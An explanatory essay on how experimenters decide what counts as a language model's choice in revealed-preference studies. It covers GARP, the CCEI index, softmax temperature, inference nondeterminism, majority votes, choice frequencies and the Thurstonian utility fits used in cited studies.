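# What counts as a language model's choice in revealed-preference experiments

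## What the experimenter sees when the subject is a language model

A revealed-preference experiment infers what an agent prefers from what it chooses. Economists have run such experiments on shoppers, students, children, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Recently, they and AI researchers have also run them on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out how much risk a model takes with someone's money or which states of the world it ranks above others. These experiments all assume that the experimenter can write down what the subject chose, which is usually easy with a person. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, may answer differently when the same question is repeated, and gives answers that vary with the wording, so the experimenter must first decide what to count as its choice.

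### Preferences from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), but they kept the technique of deriving an ordering from observed choices and checking whether the choices break the rules that any ordering must obey. In the simplest version, an agent who takes x from a set that also contains y reveals that x is at least as good as y. The inference requires no claim about the agent's mind, which is partly why anyone can apply it to a machine.

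A utility function summarises such an ordering by giving each option a number, with x getting a higher number than y exactly when the agent prefers x to y. Only the order matters, so any rescaling that preserves it works equally well. A utility function can exist only if the preferences are complete (the agent can compare any two options) and transitive (if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, it also prefers x to z). If the agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, no utility function exists, because x's number would have to be higher than itself. The encyclopedia illustrates the practical cost of such a cycle with an example of what philosophers call a money pump. A stamp collector has cyclic preferences over three stamps and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers, so after three swaps she holds the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer.

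Many economic experiments use budgets instead of pairs of options. The subject sees prices, has a fixed sum to spend, and picks a bundle of goods. This choice ranks the chosen bundle against every other bundle the subject could have afforded. The method needs some assumption that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that without one, any set of purchases fits a consumer who is indifferent between everything.

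With that assumption in place, the relevant test is the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on each of two days. On Monday apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and the shopper buys four apples and two loaves. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and four loaves. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only $8. Each purchase therefore implies that the shopper prefers that day's basket to the other, and no utility function that rises with the amount of food can explain both. GARP rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a longer chain of purchases. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat published a theorem showing that a well-behaved utility function can explain a finite set of purchases if and only if the purchases satisfy GARP.

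GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so researchers mostly use the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how severe a failure is. The index counts a basket as rejected only if it cost no more than a given fraction of what the shopper spent, and its value is the largest fraction at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper above scores 0.8. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, interpret a score of 0.95 to mean that some utility function ranks each chosen basket above every basket more than 5 percent cheaper. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that the index can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if a rejected basket would have cost exactly the whole budget. Drawing the prices at random nearly eliminates this problem.

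In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early revealed-preference experiment on a language model. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo sets of 25 budget decisions, each with 100 points to divide between two goods. Depending on the setting, the goods were two risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to oneself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each of the four settings 100 times and computed a CCEI for each set of 25 decisions. Andrews reports average scores above 0.997 in all four settings, higher than those of people who faced comparable tasks. GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date, but the way they counted choices is still instructive. They treated one answer as the model's choice from each budget, and each set of 25 answers as one decision-maker.

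### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters such as the letter A. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out what happens when it writes one. The model takes in the prompt and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that the experimenter can often choose, then

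p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

The software divides each logit by the temperature, exponentiates the results, and divides each exponential by their sum so that the probabilities add up to one. It then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token. A run is one complete generation of an answer, with the prompt and settings fixed.

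Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy example in which a customer-service system has four possible next tokens, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. Temperature changes their probabilities as follows.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
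| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The logits and the ranking of the four tokens are the same in every row, but the temperature changes how often the lower-ranked tokens are drawn. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one. A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software usually takes the top token without drawing.

The draw is the only random step in this procedure. If the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the numerical conditions are fixed, the same input gives the same logits, and the draw also repeats if the experimenter reuses the same stream of pseudo-random numbers. But commercial services process requests in batches of varying composition and update their systems, so the same input can produce slightly different probabilities.

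### Asking for one letter

Most preference experiments on language models avoid long answers. They use a forced choice, a prompt that offers fixed options and asks for one label only. A prompt modelled on the one in Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looks like this:

> Which of these two portfolios would you rather hold for a year?
>
> Option A: expected return 5%, standard deviation 10%.
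>
> Option B: expected return 12%, standard deviation 20%.
>
> Answer with A or B and nothing else.

Buchanan and Foster also add the words "I choose Option" at the end, so that the natural next token is the letter. The format works for almost anything that fits in a sentence. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare 500 possible states of the world, including receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property.

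The forced-choice prompt has no label for "neither" or "I don't mind", so a model with no preference between the options still produces a letter. The letter alone doesn't show whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

Researchers who study people have a similar problem, since people also change their answers. To estimate a choice probability, the chance that a subject picks one option over another, they have to ask the same question many times. Earlier studies had found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a brain region involved in valuing options, produce more cycles than healthy people do, but it was unclear whether the patients' preferences were intransitive or only variable. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) gave their subjects each of ten pairs 15 times, in each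 of three categories of goods. The patients' answers varied more than those of healthy subjects but were compatible with transitive preferences throughout.

Fifteen repeats is a lot to ask of a person and still gives a coarse estimate. Someone who picks x over y 70 percent of the time will pick x in fewer than half of 15 trials about one time in twenty. A person also changes slightly over the trials, so the repeats are not exact re-runs. In a snack-choice experiment reported in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, participants saw some pairs twice in one session, and their two choices matched less often the further apart the presentations were.

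With a language model, an experimenter can avoid both sampling error and carryover between questions. If the model's weights are public, a single pass through the network gives the logits of A and B, and softmax converts them into the exact choice probability. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that human subjects require repeated trials and statistical inference, while a model can supply the probabilities directly. The experimenter can prevent carryover by opening a new session for every question, as Buchanan and Foster do.

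Reading the probabilities directly is only sometimes possible. Many commercial providers hide their models' logits. Buchanan and Foster read logits from seven open-weight models, but for five commercial ones they had to use repeated sampling or whatever token probabilities the provider revealed. Song and colleagues excluded closed models because they worried that a provider might change a model without changing its name, or that undisclosed adjustments after training might override the probabilities they wanted to measure. Direct reading also requires the model to write its answer first. If it reasons in text before giving a letter, the letter's probability depends on that reasoning, which differs from run to run.

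### What to write down

A recording convention is the rule that turns a model's outputs into the data point called its choice. The experimenter can record one answer per question. They can also ask the same question many times and record either the most common answer (the modal answer) or the share of runs in which each option won (the choice frequencies). They can record the token probabilities instead of sampling. They can let the model reason in writing first and record its final answer. They can also pool, which means averaging choices over several frames before testing them for consistency. A frame is anything in the prompt that varies while the options stay the same, such as the order of the options, the wording, the persona the model is told to adopt, or the task around the question. Studies combine these conventions. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, sample repeatedly, swap the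 order of the two options, and add up the counts.

The convention for what counts as a choice affects the measured consistency, because tests for cycles and the CCEI are computed only from what the experimenter recorded. It also partly determines whose preferences the data could describe: those of the trained network, of a character it plays, or of some average over many characters. Andrews points out that a consistency test attributes all the answers to a single agent, and recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions, since it is unclear why answers given in different roles should agree. Pooling answers over twenty personas produces something closer to an election result than to one voter's ranking.

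### One noisy scale and three options

The conventions are easier to compare using a model whose choices we already understand. The random utility model is economists' standard description of a subject who has steady values but does not always act on them. Each option's value varies from occasion to occasion, and the subject takes whichever option has the highest value at that moment. Mazeika and colleagues fit a version of this model to their data in which the values follow a bell curve.

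The description of a choice as steady values plus random noise is exact for token sampling. Buchanan and Foster show that drawing a token by softmax is equivalent to adding a random number to each logit and picking the token with the largest sum. Each random number is drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, and multiplied by the temperature. The logits are the steady values, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. In a study of people, the noise term covers everything about the decision that the researcher cannot see, but here it is only the randomness of the draw.

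The odds that a model picks one label over another are exp(gap / T), where the gap is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model picks x over y with probability 0.70, and y over z with the same probability. In each case the odds are 7 to 3 and the gap is about 0.847. If all three options sit on one scale, the gaps add up, so x is about 1.695 above z. The odds of x against z are then 49 to 9, and the model picks x over z with probability 49/58, or about 0.845.

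These three probabilities, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.845, are the example for everything that follows. They come from three separate prompts, one for each pair. Within a single prompt, the logits always form a ranking because they are numbers. Across prompts, as Buchanan and Foster stress, nothing in the architecture makes the gaps between logits add up, and whether they do is a question for experiment. The example assumes that they do, and that the order of the options makes no difference. Its model always ranks x above y above z, and only the draw varies, so any inconsistency that appears under a recording convention comes from the draw and from how the experimenter recorded it.

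## Recording one answer per question

The simplest way to record a choice is to ask each question once and write down the answer. This takes the fewest queries, which matters because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of options. The 500 states of the world that Mazeika and colleagues compared form 124,750 pairs. Recording one answer also fits the way people use these models. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two funds to buy usually reads one reply, and a program that uses a model to decide whether to grant a refund acts on the one label it returns. An experimenter who wants to know what that user or program will get should record single answers at the temperature the product uses.

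Whether a trader can exploit the model also depends on its single answers. The model in the three-option example has choice probabilities of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.845. If it holds x, a trader can offer it z in exchange for x and a small fee, opening a new session for each offer until the model accepts. That takes between six and seven offers on average. Swapping z for y and then y for x takes about 1.4 offers each. After roughly nine offers the model holds x again and has paid three fees, provided the fees are too small to affect its choices. The model's ranking stays the same throughout, so the trader's profit comes entirely from noise in the answers.

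For someone who wants to know whether the model has a ranking at all, though, single answers are a poor guide.

### How often a consistent model produces a cycle

Three options make three pairs, and each pair has two possible answers, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Six of them fit a ranking. The other two are cycles: x over y, y over z and z over x, or the same three choices reversed. Write p(xy) for the probability that the model picks x over y. If the experimenter asks each question in a separate session, the three draws are independent, their probabilities multiply, and the chance of a cycle is

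p(xy) p(yz) p(zx) + p(yx) p(zy) p(xz)

In the example at temperature 1, the probability of a cycle is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.155 + 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.845, or about 15.2 percent, even though the model's logits put the three options on one consistent scale. Changing the temperature changes this probability but not the scale.

| Temperature | x over y, and y over z | x over z | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
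| 0.25 | 0.967 | 0.999 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.967 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.845 | 15.2% |
| 2 | 0.604 | 0.700 | 21.9% |
| Very high (coin flips) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 25% |

If each answer is a coin flip, all eight sets of answers are equally likely and two of them are cycles, so cycles occur 25 percent of the time. A model whose options sit on one logit scale cannot exceed that rate at any temperature, so a true rate well above 25 percent would be evidence of something other than sampling noise. A rate below 25 percent could come from noise alone or from something else.

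Suppose an experimenter records one answer per question on 1,000 separate sets of three options and counts 152 cycles. The model might have a consistent ranking in every set but answer noisily, as in the example. Or it might answer without noise and have cyclic preferences in 152 sets and consistent rankings in the other 848. Asking every question again would distinguish the two cases, because the noiseless model would produce the same 152 cycles, while the noisy one would repeat only about 23 of them and add about 129 new ones. A cycle count from single answers therefore mixes noise with incoherence, and one model may show fewer cycles than another only because the gaps between its logits are wider.

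### Temperature zero

An obvious remedy is to set the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the top token. The example model then picks x over y, y over z and x over z every time. If a cycle appears at temperature zero, the random draw cannot have caused it.

Recording only the temperature-zero answer hides near-ties. A cycle of three choices, each made with a probability of 0.51, counts as much as one with probabilities of 0.99, even though a slight bias towards one answer letter could be enough to produce it. Rewording a question reverses the recorded choice if it moves the probability from 0.51 to 0.49, but a much larger shift, from 0.99 to 0.60, does not change it.

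Answers at temperature zero are also less repeatable than one might expect. Computers store a model's numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the sum. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025, attributes the changing order to batching. The software processes requests in batches and adds numbers in a different order for batches of different sizes, and the size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The standard operations in a language model give identical results when they run again on identical inputs, so the cause is not the one commonly given, that a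 graphics chip does many things at once and finishes them in an unpredictable order. Fixing the seed of the random-number generator does not stop the order from changing, because the seed controls only the draw, as Hydari and Iqbal point out.

Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and 8 as New York City. When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. This software is slower, and in a separate test with a smaller model, an improved version of it took 42 seconds for work that the ordinary software did in 26. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*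 (2025) reports that the number and version of the chips also change the output.

Small differences between runs affect a forced choice less than a longer answer, because the letter is the first thing the model writes and there is no earlier text in which they can build up. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that the letter can still change if the top two scores are close. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times on four open-weight models, alongside varying other requests, and recorded the token probabilities. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities changed noticeably only when they were well away from 0 and 1. This follows from softmax. With two options, a small change in the logit gap changes the probability p by p(1 − p) times as much, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at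 p = 0.99.

Only about 1 percent of the tokens that Fu and colleagues tracked varied in probability by as much as five percentage points. This figure somewhat overstates the models' stability, because most of the tracked tokens had probabilities near zero and could hardly change. A five-point change would not reverse a choice at 0.70, but it could easily reverse one at 0.51. An experimenter who asks once at temperature zero will therefore get stable answers for clear preferences. For near-ties, the answer may depend on the server's load, and nothing in the record shows which pairs are near-ties. Software that fixes the order of the additions makes the answer repeatable, but it doesn't make a near-tie any less close.

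### Each run as a separate subject

Budget experiments need many choices from one decision-maker because GARP compares purchases with each other. Several studies get these choices by treating each run, or each conversation containing a series of budget decisions, as a separate subject.

Chen and colleagues set this pattern in 2023 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used a temperature of zero, so the runs could differ only through their randomly generated prices and any numerical noise from the service. Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each setting satisfied GARP, whereas 99.9 percent of simulated subjects who chose at random violated it. In the worst setting, sharing money with a stranger, 19 runs failed GARP, yet the average CCEI was 0.997, which means that the failing runs averaged about 0.98. The pass rate and the index can differ this much because dividing 100 points, unlike a forced choice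 between two options, allows small errors, which lower the index only slightly.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all of which now have stronger successors. Each model completed 100 simulations of an investment task and 100 of a task in which it divided money with a stranger, with 25 decisions per simulation. The baseline used each provider's default temperature, from 0.3 for DeepSeek to 1 for GPT-4o, and presented one budget per conversation turn, with earlier turns kept in the context. One variation put all 25 budgets in a single prompt, and another replaced the free division of points with a list of 21 options. The table gives the average CCEI for the investment task before the slash and for the sharing task after it.

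| Model | Baseline | All 25 in one prompt | List of 21 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

In comparable studies, people average between 0.881 and 0.980 on the investment task and between 0.860 and 0.967 on the sharing task. The two large models score above both ranges in the baseline, and their scores barely change with the format. The two small models look either more rational or less rational than people, depending on the format. Chen and colleagues had found the same sensitivity to format in GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose scores fell to between 0.780 and 0.908 when it had to choose from 11 listed options.

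One hundred runs of a model differ from a sample of 100 people because they all come from the same weights, and the experimenter partly controls how much they vary. When Chen and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5 and 1, the average CCEI hardly moved, but some of the preferences they estimated from the runs became more spread out, so the variety of tastes across runs depends on the temperature setting. More runs give a more precise average for one model at one temperature, and that average can legitimately be compared with people's. The spread between runs is much harder to interpret, and whether a single run is a subject in any deeper sense is a separate question.

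### Earlier answers in the context

Asking several questions in one conversation is also a problem, because the model can use its earlier answers to make later ones consistent with them. A model produces each token from its context, which is all the text before that token, including its own earlier answers.

The three-option example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose the experimenter asks about x and y, then y and z, then x and z in one conversation, and whenever the first two answers imply a third, the model gives it. Its answers then never form a cycle, whereas they do 15.2 percent of the time in separate sessions, even though its first two choices are as noisy as before. In 9 percent of conversations it picks y over x and z over y, and so picks z over x, which reverses its usual ranking. Scored one conversation at a time, its answers look like those of a population of perfectly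 rational subjects, some of whom have opposite tastes.

Something like this may explain why higher temperatures widened the spread of GPT-3.5-Turbo's estimated preferences without lowering its CCEI. The budget studies cannot settle it, because the models had their earlier answers in context. Chen and colleagues sent the 25 questions "continuously, without interruption", which they said was to reduce variance. Wang and colleagues kept the earlier dialogue in their baseline. Their single-prompt version does not isolate the decisions either, because a model that writes 25 answers in one reply has the first 24 in its context when it writes the last. The two small models scored low in that version, so having earlier answers in context does not guarantee consistency, but this does not show how any of the four models would score without them.

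A model can also be consistent by following a crude rule. If it puts 50 points on each good at every price, it satisfies GARP perfectly, because a textbook utility function leads to the same purchases. It would also pass Chen and colleagues' check that the model bought relatively less of a good as its relative price rose, since 50 points buy less of a good that has become more expensive. Their estimates of GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences are better evidence against a fixed split, because they imply that the model shifted spending towards the cheaper good. Even so, a model that has answered a few budgets by some rule can copy that rule from its context, and a high CCEI would then mainly show that it continues patterns well.

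Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the earlier dialogue because people also make such decisions in sequence. This is reasonable for a comparison with people, since human subjects remember their earlier choices and may also try to be consistent. But it is the wrong design for testing whether the model brings stable preferences to each new question. Andrews proves that random prices make a CCEI of 1 equivalent to satisfying GARP when each choice depends only on its own prices and income. Keeping the dialogue also violates this condition, because earlier budgets and answers can influence later choices.

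Starting a new session for every budget would solve these problems, but the experimenter could no longer treat each conversation as one subject. Nothing would determine which answer to the first budget belongs with which answer to the second. With 100 answers to each of 25 budgets, an experimenter could assemble 100<sup>25</sup> different "subjects" by picking one answer per budget, and some would be more consistent than others.

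### One model as one subject

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave each of 39 models a single series of 161 rounds instead of simulating populations. Each round contained the same five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings, with answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first round was unrestricted. In every later round, the model had to pick one of 100 listed combinations of answers, all of which met a budget-like constraint. In some rounds, for instance, agreement with one question counted twice as much as agreement with any other, and every combination on the list had a weighted total of 12. In other rounds, disagreement with some of the questions counted toward the total instead. A model with stable moral views should make these trade-offs consistently.

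The lists are random selections, so they may omit the combination a model would have preferred and cause its choices to contradict each other. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated datasets that picked at random from the same lists. Two models beat 99 percent of their random datasets, seven beat 95 percent, and nine beat 90 percent. If all 39 models chose at random, about two would beat 95 percent by luck, so the result suggests that some models did have structured preferences. The other thirty were hard to distinguish from random choosers, and a few produced text that nearly stated they were choosing at random. For example, mistral-medium's choice included the note, "This is just a random selection as I don't have personal preferences." Several others always picked Option 1, which amounts to random choice when the lists are in random order.

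One answer per round is not enough to tell whether those thirty models had no moral preferences, had weak ones that the draw obscured, or were unable to handle a list of 100 options. The random benchmark allows for the gaps in the lists, but it does not distinguish between these explanations.

The studies also handled unusable answers differently. Seror sent the question up to two more times and then left the round blank. Wang and colleagues kept asking until they had 25 valid answers. Chen and colleagues dropped invalid responses, which rose from 4.7 percent at temperature 0.5 to 9.8 percent at temperature 1. The recorded choices therefore include only usable answers, so a model that often declines to choose may look more decisive than it is.

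Seror's results probably differ from the near-perfect scores in the two-good experiments largely because the tests differ. With only two goods, every longer cycle contains a direct contradiction between two purchases, so a budget test has fewer ways to fail. Andrews suggests that tests with more goods and more budgets would be more demanding. Results for people are consistent with this. In the 2023 experiment, people divided points between two goods 25 times, and their average CCEIs were between 0.963 and 0.985. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) analysed an older experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. A model's CCEI is informative mainly when compared with the scores of people or random choosers who faced the same budgets.

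## Repeating the question: majority answers and choice frequencies

If single answers mix noise with incoherence, the experimenter can ask each question many times and tally the answers for each pair, such as seven for x and three for y. The experimenter can then keep only the majority answer, "x over y", or keep the frequency of choosing x, 0.7. Majority answers are easy to test for cycles but hide how close the split was. Frequencies show this, but it is less obvious what would make a set of them inconsistent.

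### Majority answers

In the three-option example, all three choice probabilities exceed one half, so with enough runs the majority answers are x over y, y over z and x over z, and the cycles disappear. The same is true at any temperature for any model whose options all have logits on one scale, because the option with the higher logit in each pair is chosen with probability above one half.

With a limited number of runs, the majority answer can still be wrong. The table shows how often this happens for a clear preference and for a weak one, and how often the majority answers in the example form a cycle.

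| Runs per pair | Majority wrong at 0.70 | Majority wrong at 0.55 | Chance of a cycle in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 45% | 15.2% |
| 3 | 22% | 43% | 8.3% |
| 9 | 10% | 38% | 1.5% |
| 25 | 2% | 31% | 0.03% |
| 101 | Under 0.01% | 16% | Under 0.01% |

Cycles become rare faster than errors do. In the example, a single error produces a cycle only if it is in the choice between x and z, the easiest pair. Any other cycle requires two errors.

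An even number of runs also allows ties. When the true probability is 0.70, ten runs give the wrong majority about 5 percent of the time and a tie about 10 percent. When it is 0.55, they give the wrong majority about 26 percent of the time and a tie about 23 percent, so they give the right answer only about half the time.

The number of runs needed to find the model's more likely answer grows with the inverse square of the distance between that answer's probability and one half. Getting the right majority 95 percent of the time takes about 15 runs when the probability is 0.70, 270 when it is 0.55 and 6,800 when it is 0.51. Few experimenters will do 6,800 runs to settle one near-tie, and they probably shouldn't, because the majority answer, like an answer at temperature zero, is the same whether the probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

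When the model answers a forced choice by giving the letter first, a single run at temperature zero can replace a majority vote. Temperature doesn't change which letter is most likely, so the modal answer at any temperature is the one the model gives at temperature zero, except in near-ties that numerical noise can flip. Voting makes more sense when the provider doesn't let the experimenter set the temperature, or when the model reasons in writing before it answers, since a single run at temperature zero would then follow only one of many possible lines of reasoning.

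Recording the majority answer is also right when the product itself uses a majority vote. The trader in the previous section profited from a model that gave one answer to each offer. If a program put each offer to the model 25 times and followed the majority, the trader would wait a very long time for a mistake. But someone who reads a single reply from the example model gets the minority answer to the question about x and y 30 percent of the time, and a record of majority answers doesn't show this.

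### Ties and indifference

An experimenter can break ties with a coin flip, drop the tied pairs, or record them as indifference. A coin flip adds noise. Dropping the pairs removes the hardest comparisons and makes the model look more consistent than it is. Recording indifference seems the most faithful, but an exact tie is a poor test of it, because a model that is indifferent, in the sense of choosing each option half the time, ties in only about 25 percent of ten-run tallies.

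It is more sensible to count a split as a preference only if it reaches some threshold, say 7 to 3. Ten runs are too few for this to work well. An indifferent model produces a split at least that wide 34 percent of the time. A model that chooses one option with a true probability of 0.70 produces a narrower split, and so looks indifferent, also 34 percent of the time. More runs reduce both errors.

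Thresholds can also make a model with consistent logits appear to violate a textbook ranking, and more runs do not fix this. Suppose a model picks x over y with probability 0.58 and y over z with probability 0.58, and all three options sit on one logit scale. It then picks x over z with probability 0.656. With a threshold of 0.60, the experimenter records indifference between x and y, indifference between y and z, and a preference for x over z. This is impossible in a textbook ranking, where two options that are each as good as y are as good as each other. An experimenter who uses a threshold should therefore count only cycles in which every step is a recorded preference.

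### Choice frequencies

Keeping the frequency avoids a cut-off. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. At p = 0.70, the error is about 0.14 for 10 runs, 0.10 for 20 and 0.05 for 100. A tally of 7 to 3 is therefore compatible with anything from a near-tie to a strong preference.

Small samples also make a model look more decisive than it is. If a model chooses between two options 20 times, with equal probability each time, the more common answer will appear about 11.8 times on average. Its measured confidence would then be 59 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent.

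Frequencies also depend on the temperature, so a reported frequency describes a model at one temperature. An experimenter can make a model more decisive by lowering the temperature.

### One utility scale for 500 outcomes

The main study built on choice frequencies is *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models, 18 of them with open weights, forced-choice questions about 500 states of the world. The newest models date from 2024. For each pair of states, they ran the prompt ten times in each order at temperature 1, which gave 20 answers.

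Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have taken nearly 2.5 million answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues instead asked about 8,965 pairs, which took roughly 180,000 answers. They began with a random selection of pairs in which every outcome appeared twice, and estimated a utility for each outcome. They then added pairs in batches, choosing outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, and re-estimated the utilities after each batch. Close pairs are more informative because a model's choice between outcomes with very different utilities is easy to predict.

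The utilities come from a Thurstonian model, which takes its name from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It is a random utility model in which the value of each outcome follows a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ, independently of the other outcomes. The difference between two such values also follows a bell curve, so the probability of picking x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²) )

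where Φ(k) is the chance that a standard bell-curve value falls below k. If the means are equal, the fraction is zero and the probability is 0.5. If x's mean is one unit higher and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 0.76. Raising y's standard deviation to 3 lowers it to 0.62. An outcome that the model values erratically therefore has a large σ, which pulls all its comparisons towards one half. A computer searches for the 1,000 numbers, two per outcome, that best reproduce the observed frequencies.

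The Thurstonian model's bell curve and the softmax rule give almost the same predictions. If x beats y 70 percent of the time, y beats z equally often, and all standard deviations are equal, the Thurstonian model predicts that x beats z 85.3 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent under softmax. Telling the two apart on one triple of options would take thousands of runs.

Twenty answers per pair are enough to fit the utilities, though too few to estimate a single pair's frequency precisely. Each outcome appears in about 36 of the comparisons, so roughly 700 answers help estimate its mean utility. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge this imprecision and report that adding more answers barely changed the utilities.

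They also re-estimated the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at other temperatures, and the fitted means correlated above 0.99 in both models. Softmax nearly guarantees this, because on a single logit scale, changing the temperature multiplies every gap by the same factor, and rescaling doesn't affect a correlation. The result shows that the estimation works, but it is only weak evidence that the preferences are stable. Changing the number of runs affected GPT-4o's means more than changing the temperature did.

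### What "below 1 percent" means

To measure transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and computed the probability of a cycle. They report that it fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1 percent in the largest ones. It is unclear whether this figure is the chance that three single answers form a cycle or the share of triples whose majority answers do, because the appendix they cite for the method covers the study's limitations instead.

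Their random baseline is only a partial clue to how they counted cycles. If every answer is a coin flip, and a coin also breaks any ties, a quarter of triples form cycles under either definition. That is −0.602 on the base-10 logarithmic scale of their chart. They report −0.484, or about 33 percent, so they must have counted in some other way, perhaps because of how they treated ties. For GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the study, they report −1.61, or about 2.5 percent, so the headline figure does not apply to it.

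The definition affects how consistent a model must be to achieve a low cycle rate. If the figure describes single answers, a cycle rate of 1 percent would be a strong result. For three equally spaced options on one logit scale, it requires the model to pick x over y, and y over z, about 93 percent of the time. If the figure describes majorities of 20 answers, much noisier models can achieve the same rate. The example model, which produces cycles 15.2 percent of the time when asked each question once, would produce them about 0.1 percent of the time.

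GPT-4o's average confidence, the share of answers that went to the more common choice, was 90.3 percent. It would therefore probably produce few cycles from single answers too, but the published figures do not show how many. A study that reports a cycle rate should also report how many answers went into each recorded choice and how it treated ties.

### Testing the fitted utility

Fitted utilities cannot show a cycle. In the Thurstonian model, x beats y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher mean, and means are numbers, which always form a ranking. The fitting procedure will produce 500 means whether the answers come from a language model with firm preferences, a language model with cyclic preferences throughout, or coin flips, so a list of fitted utilities is not evidence that the language model has utilities.

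The evidence has to come from choices that were not used to fit the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues set aside randomly chosen pairs and checked how often the fitted utilities predicted the more common answer. Utilities fitted to coin flips were right 50.3 percent of the time, and those fitted to GPT-4o's answers were right 92.0 percent of the time. Across the 23 models, accuracy rose with general ability, as measured by MMLU, a standard knowledge test. Cyclic preferences would have lowered the accuracy, so GPT-4o's answers must largely follow a single ordering.

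It is unclear how fine that ordering is, because most randomly chosen pairs are easy. A model could sort the 500 outcomes into six equal tiers, always prefer the higher tier, and choose at random between outcomes in the same tier. About 16.5 percent of random pairs would fall within one tier. The fitted utilities would correctly predict half of those choices and all the others, an accuracy of about 92 percent. Only triples within a single tier could form cycles, so the overall cycle rate would be about 0.7 percent. This model would match GPT-4o's accuracy and have fewer cycles, even though it would have no preference between most outcomes of similar value. Experimenters can check for this by reporting accuracy separately for pairs whose fitted means are close.

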